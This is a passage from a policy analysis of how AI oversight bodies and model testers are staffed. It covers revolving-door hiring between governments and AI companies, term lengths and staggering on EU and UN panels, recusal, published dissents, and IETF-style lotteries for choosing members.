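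Whether waiting periods make officials stricter is less clear. Agencies where staff clustered below the threshold issued fewer and less costly rules, and *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023), the researchers' own summary in ProMarket, adds that they took fewer enforcement actions. The researchers read this as leniency, but those agencies also had different powers and oversaw better-paid industries, so the comparison is much looser than one between decisions by the same patent examiner. Kalmenovitz and colleagues review earlier studies, which found that such restrictions had little effect on state utility commissioners or state legislators but a significant effect on congressional staff. Congressional staff often sell their connections, and the Cato Institute points out that connections lose value during a wait.

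The evidence on recruitment comes from a model by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, who estimate that abolishing the federal rule would raise recruitment by 0.1 percent and leniency by 1.3 percent. Both effects are small, perhaps because the rule is mild. A ban on taking industry jobs at all would most affect people with the best offers, who are already the hardest to keep. Lucca and colleagues found that bank regulators with advanced degrees stayed about two years less than others; the typical stay was six years. About 88 percent of all bank regulators who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later.

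Higher public pay is the usual complement to a waiting period. *Conscientious regulation and post-regulatory employment restrictions* (Brezis and Weiss, 1997) presents a theoretical model in which a firm offers a regulator a well-paid future job if lax regulation would earn the firm more than the extra wages cost. Better public pay makes the offer less tempting, and a waiting period reduces its value. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against adopting a waiting period on the basis of their findings alone, partly because the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder even as it biases them.

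### Who has moved in AI

Published counts of moves between government and AI companies cover senior officials and political appointees, and do not count separately the people who test models. The largest, the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), found 98 former senior officials in the AI industry by August. The project campaigns against corporate influence and defines the industry broadly, including chip makers, investors and consultancies with AI clients. It does not give the total number of senior officials who left, so the count cannot show whether AI companies hired an unusual share of them. It also acknowledges that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out some career officials, who would have had less reason to please a future employer if they did not expect to leave.

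In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, a newsletter from the same group, Dardari (2026) calls such hiring a tool for winning lax regulation and lucrative contracts. That may be the companies' motive, but a list of jobs does not show that anyone granted a favour.

Companies have also recruited from the Trump administration. By October 2026, Anthropic had appointed at least two former administration officials that year, one of them to its board, and OpenAI had hired at least three, according to the Chinese news report *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (Eastmoney, 2026). *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's recruits include Dean Ball, the architect of Trump's AI Action Plan, who joined to lead a new policy team. In November, OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll to work on national security, two months after he left office as Army secretary,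 according to *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit* (Carter, 2026).

These people mostly bring political knowledge and contacts. Elizabeth Kelly's move from the US testing centre to Anthropic is closer to the patent examiners' case. So are the moves of the two British officials who left the UK institute's parent department for Anthropic, but three people are far too few to show a pattern.

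### What carries over to AI testers

A patent examiner can choose among hundreds of law firms, but a tester of frontier models has perhaps half a dozen obvious employers in industry and is likely to test models from most of them. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) maps the field's leaders and calls their network small and dense, with about 60 people linked to some 40 organisations. If testers are lenient towards every prospective employer, as the examiners were, comparing companies would not reveal it, because no company would be a neutral benchmark. A tester who has already settled on one company might also be harsh with its rivals.

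The sums are also much larger in AI. A US patent examiner with two years' experience earns about $75,000 to $104,000, and a newly qualified patent attorney up to $160,000. Suppose an AI company offers a tester shares worth $2 million over four years. Raising the tester's chance of that offer by two percentage points would be worth $10,000 a year, before any rise in the share price. A one-year wait would cost the tester $500,000 in shares. Public pay cannot match that, so Brezis and Weiss's scheme would have to rely mostly on the waiting period, at a far higher cost to the recruit.

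SEC lawyers seem to have stayed tough because their victories were public and could impress any law firm that might hire them. This incentive is weaker for testers when an institute keeps their reports confidential. The developer may learn how good a tester is, but rival employers and the public don't. In that respect a tester is more like a patent examiner, whose work the future employer sees but almost nobody else checks.

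Even so, the skill account probably holds for much of the job. A tester who breaks a model's safeguards shows the developer a skill it needs, and the developer can fix the flaw before release. But a finding that the model is too dangerous to release could cost the company billions. The prospect of a job there may therefore encourage thorough testing and mild conclusions. If so, the judgements made late in the process need the most scrutiny, such as whether a flaw counts as serious or whether the institute should ask for another two weeks.

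Institutes can check those judgements more easily than the patent office can, because their testers work in teams and leave detailed logs. A colleague with no plans to join a developer could review the conclusions. Institutes will not have enough decisions for a useful statistical comparison for some time. A four-in-five chance of detecting a difference as large as the examiners' 8.5 points would require more than 400 decisions in each group, and the UK institute had tested just over 30 models by July 2026. It could still start recording who made each judgement and where that person went to work next.

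## How the bodies compare and what different terms would do

None of the AI bodies staggers its members' terms on purpose. The first table shows who fills the seats and how long they may serve.

| Body | Size | Who appoints | Term | Renewal | Staggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | More than 200 experts | National standards bodies | Open-ended | Not needed | No |
| Authors of the EU code | 13 | AI Office | Until they finished the code | None | No |
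| EU scientific panel | 60 | European Commission | 2 years | No maximum | No |
| EU advisory forum | 174, plus 5 permanent members | European Commission | 2 years | Once | No |
| UN panel | 40 | General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation | 3 years | No rule | No |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Less than a third of UK AISI's staff | Commerce Department | No fixed term for the director | Not applicable | Not applicable |
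| UK AISI | About 200 to 250 staff | The institute, under civil service rules | Up to 2 years for staff hired without open competition | Through open competition | Only because people start at different times |

The authors of the EU code have disbanded, so the second table leaves them out.

| Body | Ties to AI companies | Pay | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | Allowed | From the expert's employer | None |
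| EU scientific panel | No job or contract with a provider that could affect independence | Only for tasks the AI Office requests | Possible if the Commission appoints a member to evaluate a model |
| EU advisory forum | Allowed | None announced | None |
| UN panel | Allowed, but members must disclose conflicts | No fee in the founding resolution | None |
| CAISSI | Federal ethics rules apply | Salary | Through voluntary agreements |
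| UK AISI | Staff declare interests and may have to sell shares | Salary, up to £145,000 for technical staff | Through voluntary agreements |

Only the two government institutes regularly test models before release, and they need the developers' consent. The strictest rule on company ties applies to the EU's scientific panel, whose members mostly work from evidence others have gathered. That rule can limit a company's influence on how the panel interprets a test result, but it does not affect who ran the test.

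The EU terms end around June 2028 and the UN terms in February 2029. If few members stay on, the European Commission and the UN will have to fill up to 274 seats within nine months.

The UN General Assembly limits its panel to two members per affiliation. The EU has no such limit for its scientific panel, so Charlotte Stix and Marius Hobbhahn, both of Apollo Research, could join together, and a third colleague could have joined them.

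### How often the same people appear

Four lists of names give a rough idea of how small the circle of experts is. Three cover the EU's scientific panel, the UN panel and the thirteen people who wrote the EU code. The fourth starts with the 60 people whom *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names as chair, writers or advisers. It adds 31 people from a UK government list of July 2025, whom countries and international organisations nominated to advise the chair.

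The four lists contain about 190 different people, and 14 of them appear more than once.

| Lists | People on both or all |
|---|---|
| All four | Yoshua Bengio |
| EU panel and EU code | Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard, Matthias Samwald |
| EU panel and Safety Report | Maksym Andriushchenko, Fredrik Heintz, Charlotte Stix |
| UN panel and Safety Report | Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran, Bernhard Schölkopf |
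| EU code and Safety Report | Rishi Bommasani, Nuria Oliver, Daniel Privitera, Marietje Schaake |

That is only about 7 percent, and Bengio is the only person on both the EU and UN panels. The overlap is much greater among people who write about frontier models. Eight of the code's thirteen authors are on another list. Two more, Alexander Zacherl and Nitarshan Rajkumar, helped to set up UK AISI, according to the biographies in the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Six members of the EU panel, including its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, informally reviewed the Safety Report, which brings to ten the number of the panel's 60 members who contributed to it.

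Other projects involve some of the same people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 people on its steering committee. Four of them also worked on the Safety Report, as did two of the three lead writers.

Bengio is an extreme case of overlapping membership. Besides the four roles in the table and the Singapore committee, he sits on UK AISI's advisory board, according to the AI Security Institute. He is one of many people on each body, and his experience on one presumably helps the next. But if the Safety Report, the UN panel and the EU panel all warn of the same danger, a government should not count their warnings as three independent confirmations.

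The overlap shows whom officials chose, not how many people could serve. The UN turned away most of its applicants, and the EU keeps a reserve list. Officials who find it hard to judge technical merit may rely on a candidate's earlier appointments, so each appointment makes another more likely. But experience of testing unreleased models is scarce, however many people apply.

### An illustration of terms that end together

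The numbers here are assumptions, since neither the EU panel nor the UN panel has reached its first renewal. If a panel has 60 seats and two-year terms, and half the members whose terms end get another term, the average member serves 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 years.

If all the terms end together, 30 newcomers arrive every second year, so half the panel is new in one year and nobody is new in the next. If half the seats expire each year, 15 newcomers arrive every year and make up a quarter of the panel. Averaged over time, the share of members in their first year is a quarter under either arrangement.

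Staggering has a bigger effect on the appointing authority. If all terms end on the same date, the authority can replace all 60 members that day without dismissing anybody, but with staggered terms it can replace at most 30 a year.

The four-year average hides some very long careers. Half the members would serve only two years, but one in sixteen would serve ten years or more. A cap on the number of terms removes these long careers at a modest cost:

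| Cap | Average service | Newcomers per year if staggered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 15 |
| Three terms (6 years) | 3.5 years | About 17 |
| Two terms (4 years) | 3 years | 20 |

The panel would need two extra recruits a year to ensure that nobody stayed longer than six years. Under a two-term cap it would need five extra, and they would be harder to find if the panel wants people who have tested frontier models.

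### An illustration of how long a member stays useful

Newcomers need time to learn how a body works, and meanwhile the knowledge they brought with them goes out of date. A simple formula can combine the two. Let a member's usefulness after t years be

(1 − e^(−t/a)) × e^(−t/b)

The first part rises from 0 towards 1 as the member learns the job, and reaches 63 percent after a years. The second falls from 1 towards 0 as outside knowledge goes stale, and is down to 37 percent after b years. For someone who leaves after T years, the average over the whole period is

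(b(1 − e^(−T/b)) − c(1 − e^(−T/c))) / T, where c = ab/(a + b).

Assume that a is half a year. The table gives the average for two assumed speeds of staleness.

| Years served | Average if b = 4 | Average if b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

Average usefulness peaks at about 2.2 years of service if b is 4, and at about 3.5 years if b is 10. Members are most useful earlier, after 1.1 and 1.5 years respectively, but keeping them longer raises the average until their current usefulness falls to that level.

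Several term lengths give close to the best result. If b is 10, any term from two to six years comes within about 5 percent of the best. If b is 4, two or three years are almost equally good, but six years are about 22 percent worse than the best. A one-year term is a poor choice in both cases.

Half a year may be too little time to learn the job. In the American audit data, a new audit firm took until about its fourth year to catch up on inspection results. If the learning time, a, is a full year, the best lengths of service rise to about three and five years.

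The formula leaves out contact with the companies, which keeps members' knowledge current for longer but may increase capture. Suppose that regular contact raises b from 4 to 10 but multiplies a member's independence by e^(−t/k). Contact then does more good than harm only if 1/10 + 1/k is less than 1/4, so k must be more than about 6.7 years. Nobody has measured k for AI experts. American audit partners showed no general decline over five years, but inspectors and courts were watching them.

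Even this version understates the harm from capture, because it treats a captured member as merely less useful. A biased member can make the decision worse if the vote is close or the others defer to them.

How quickly expertise goes out of date also depends on the job. A professor on a part-time panel continues to do research, and a tester at UK AISI sees new models from several companies. Both may be more up to date after three years than when they arrived. For testers with good access, the main reason to limit service is to protect their independence, and UK AISI's two-year appointments look short.

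### Staggered terms, caps and permanent staff

The EU panel could stagger its terms by giving half its members a one-time three-year term in 2028 and the rest the usual two years. It would then always keep some experienced members, as the IPCC does. Replacing members who leave early will not stagger the terms, because under the European Commission's regulation a replacement inherits the departing member's end date.

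The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, staggers the terms on its two leading committees. Under *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* (Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood), about half the seats on each committee come up for review every year. Somebody who fills a vacancy with less than a year to run also gets the next full term, and the selectors can vary the length of a term to stop too many from ending together. In January 2026 six people won seats on one of the committees, the Internet Architecture Board, and IAB (2026) thanked four departing members, so two of the six were presumably already on the board.

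Staggered terms give members little protection where officials can dismiss them at will, as two administrations did at the EPA. They would protect members better in the EU, where the regulation allows the Commission to end a panel member's term early only if the member resigns or breaks certain conditions, such as those on independence and confidentiality. But they would also protect a weak panel. A new Commission that inherited members who knew little about current models would have to wait a year to replace the second half of them.

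A cap forces members out even when they are hard to replace. California and Michigan relaxed their term limits for legislators after finding six years too short. The IETF has no cap on its two leading committees, though the people who choose their members may count long service against an incumbent. A panel could instead let former members return after a gap or advise without a vote. The IETF does something similar on the committee that chooses its leaders, where last year's chair advises but cannot vote on candidates. The outgoing and incoming committees' terms also overlap by about three months.

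Permanent staff can also retain knowledge that a body might otherwise lose when its members change, such as why an earlier panel rejected a method or which company was slow to answer questions. The Safety Report had a secretariat of nine people from UK AISI and five from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, so it did not depend only on its part-time writers.

But power tends to move to the people who stay, as it did from term-limited legislators to governors and agencies. The EU's arrangement makes this worse, because the AI Office helps run the secretariat of the panel that is supposed to warn the office about dangers it has missed. That secretariat also identifies members' conflicts of interest. Two or three analysts who answered to the panel's chair would give members some help independent of the office they advise. The chair would have to be able to hire and dismiss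 these analysts, or they would soon end up working for the secretariat in practice.

### Separate chambers and paid seats

The EU's separate forum lets companies speak openly for themselves without voting on an alert about their own models. It also lets campaigners take part without having to pass as technical specialists.

The EU AI Act requires balanced membership on its Advisory Forum, but this does not guarantee non-profits many seats. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 registered non-profits among the 174 members, or about a fifth. ECNL, a non-profit law centre with a seat on the forum, considers this too few for the required balance. The count is at best a rough guide to how many members represent the public, since trade associations are often non-profits too. The "civil society" label can also include industry groups, as in the Safety Report's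 list of reviewers, which places NASSCOM, the Indian software industry's association, under that heading. Academics on the forum may also take the public's side.

The forum was also late. According to ECNL, the Commission finished choosing members nine months after applications closed. By then, the forum had missed the chance to advise on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk AI and on amendments to the Act itself. A civil society letter, Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, welcomed the Commission's occasional consultations but argued that a standing forum would be more predictable and representative. The delay favoured companies and groups that could reach officials without a forum. It did not give the scientific panel's experts a head start, because the panel was no earlier.

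A deeper problem with separate chambers is that experts make political choices that look technical. The 2026 Safety Report covers "emerging risks" at the frontier and drops several subjects that the 2025 edition covered, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues had reasons for this, since they had consulted widely and the UN panel was to cover broader concerns. But choosing which harms to study partly means choosing whose harms matter, and expertise in machine learning does not settle that.

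The same report's review process is one way to connect the two groups. About thirty civil society organisations and eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reviewed a draft, and the writers then decided what to change. Reviewers who have a draft can object to a particular sentence, which is harder to dismiss than a general opinion.

The EU panel could use its existing power to hold hearings with stakeholders. If at least three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise one, and the secretariat must publish who took part and what they concluded. The forum has to meet only twice a year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), so hearings would also give its members a say between meetings.

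None of this helps an organisation that, like ETUC in standards work, has too few staff to attend everything it is entitled to join. Paid seats would not be expensive. For example, if the EU paid each of the forum's 36 non-profit members €450 a day for 30 days a year, it would cost €486,000 a year, compared with about €4.2 million a year in existing EU grants for standards work.

Anyone who depends on the payment may hesitate to criticise the payer, as the EPA argued about its own grant holders. A fixed fee for a whole term, which officials could not withdraw over an unwelcome opinion, would reduce this risk. The UN's approach is weaker on this point because its resolution invites companies, as well as states and foundations, to fund the panel and a related annual meeting of governments, including travel for people from developing countries. The resolution does require donors' contributions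 to be public.

Cheaper participation can achieve some of the same aim. *Nominating Committee Eligibility* (Duke, 2023) describes how the IETF used to require anyone who wanted to help choose its leaders to attend three of its last five meetings in person. Each trip took around five days. Members can now qualify by logging in to one session of each meeting, and the IETF has usually offered a free way to do so. This would help a small campaign group with travel bills, but not with the weeks of reading between meetings.

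### Recusal and published dissents

Recusal makes better use of scarce experts than a complete ban on those with conflicts, but only if somebody enforces it. FDA advisers often declared conflicts but rarely recused themselves. Someone other than the member should therefore decide when recusal is required, preferably someone who does not need that member's help to finish the task on time.

Frontier AI has so few companies that recusal can exclude a member from much of a panel's work. If five developers each accounted for a fifth of the company-specific work, a member with ties to two of them would miss 40 percent of it. A panel of 60 can assign someone else, provided the replacement has the same skill. The FDA committee that lost its only cardiologist had no such replacement. Recusal works less well for a single director, as the case of Collin Burns at the US centre showed. A waiting period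 before appointment is clearer for such a post.

If a body published dissents, readers could tell how solid an agreement is, which they cannot learn from the UN panel's report. The Safety Report carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any individual writer or adviser. Such a notice makes it easier for people to write a text together, but readers cannot tell who supports a given conclusion. The EU regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions, with exceptions for confidential material, but does not mention votes or minority views.

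The evidence on naming individual officials is mixed. SEC lawyers whose tough cases were public went on to good jobs, so being named need not discourage officials from being firm. But a patent examiner's name on a letter also lets a law firm see whom to reward. If a panel published names with every vote, an AI company could see which members had supported an alert against it, and those members might later want to work there. Officials who preferred to do nothing could also quote a lone dissenter as proof that the science was unsettled.

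A panel could publish the vote count and the minority's reasons immediately, and add the names when the members' terms end. Members would then have less to fear while they served. This delay would not protect a member who was about to look for a job, which is when the pressure is greatest, so a longer one might be necessary. Anonymity would also prevent anyone from checking a dissenter's declaration of interest until the names were published.

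### Drawing names by lot

Every year the IETF holds a lottery among qualified volunteers to choose the ten voting members of its nominating committee. The committee interviews candidates for the IETF's leadership and is free to choose among them on merit. It proposes one person for each open post, and another body must confirm the choice. In 2026 the committee had 14 posts to fill, according to the IETF's *NomCom 2026–2027* (2026).

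A volunteer must have attended three of the last five meetings, led or been secretary of a working group in the past three years, or written at least two published standards documents in the past five years. People who hold the main leadership posts cannot volunteer. Committee members cannot be candidates for the posts they are filling.

The IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026) shows how the July 2026 draw from a pool of 168 people worked. The chair used a published calculation to put the names in order, based on the winning numbers from four public lotteries in New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia. Anyone could repeat the calculation afterwards using the same numbers, which nobody could have known before the lotteries were drawn.

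Five of the first 13 names belonged to people from the Chinese company Huawei. The rules allow no more than two members with the same main affiliation, so the chair skipped three of the five. Without that limit, Huawei would have had four of the ten seats. The limit applies only at the start of the term, so a member who later changes employer keeps the seat, even if that gives one company three seats.

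A lottery is hard to rig if the pool is large. Duke calculated how many volunteers a group would need for an even chance of winning six of ten seats against 300 honest volunteers. Without the limit on affiliations, the group would need 365, or 55 percent of the pool. With the limit, three companies would have to work together and supply 771 between them. So many newcomers would be easy to notice, and they would need at least eight months to qualify through attendance.

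Industry can do well even in a fair draw, though. At least eight of the ten people chosen in 2026 worked for technology or telecoms companies, because they can afford to send people to meetings. A lottery for an AI body would have the same weakness, since AI companies employ most of the people who would qualify. It would stop officials from choosing only their allies or the same familiar names, but it would not make the pool more diverse.

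A random draw can also leave out a skill that the body needs. If an AI panel drew ten members from a pool of 168 in which ten people had tested unreleased models, there would be a 53 percent chance that it included none of them. Separate draws for each specialism would solve this, but officials would then have to define the specialisms and decide who qualified, which would give them back some of the power that the lottery was meant to remove.

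The EU could try a lottery on a small scale when a member of its scientific panel leaves, with the Commission drawing the replacement at random from the people on its reserve list who have the missing expertise. The Commission would also need to limit how many members may come from one employer. That limit would still allow members from two evaluation organisations that depend on the same developer for access, or on the same foundation for money.
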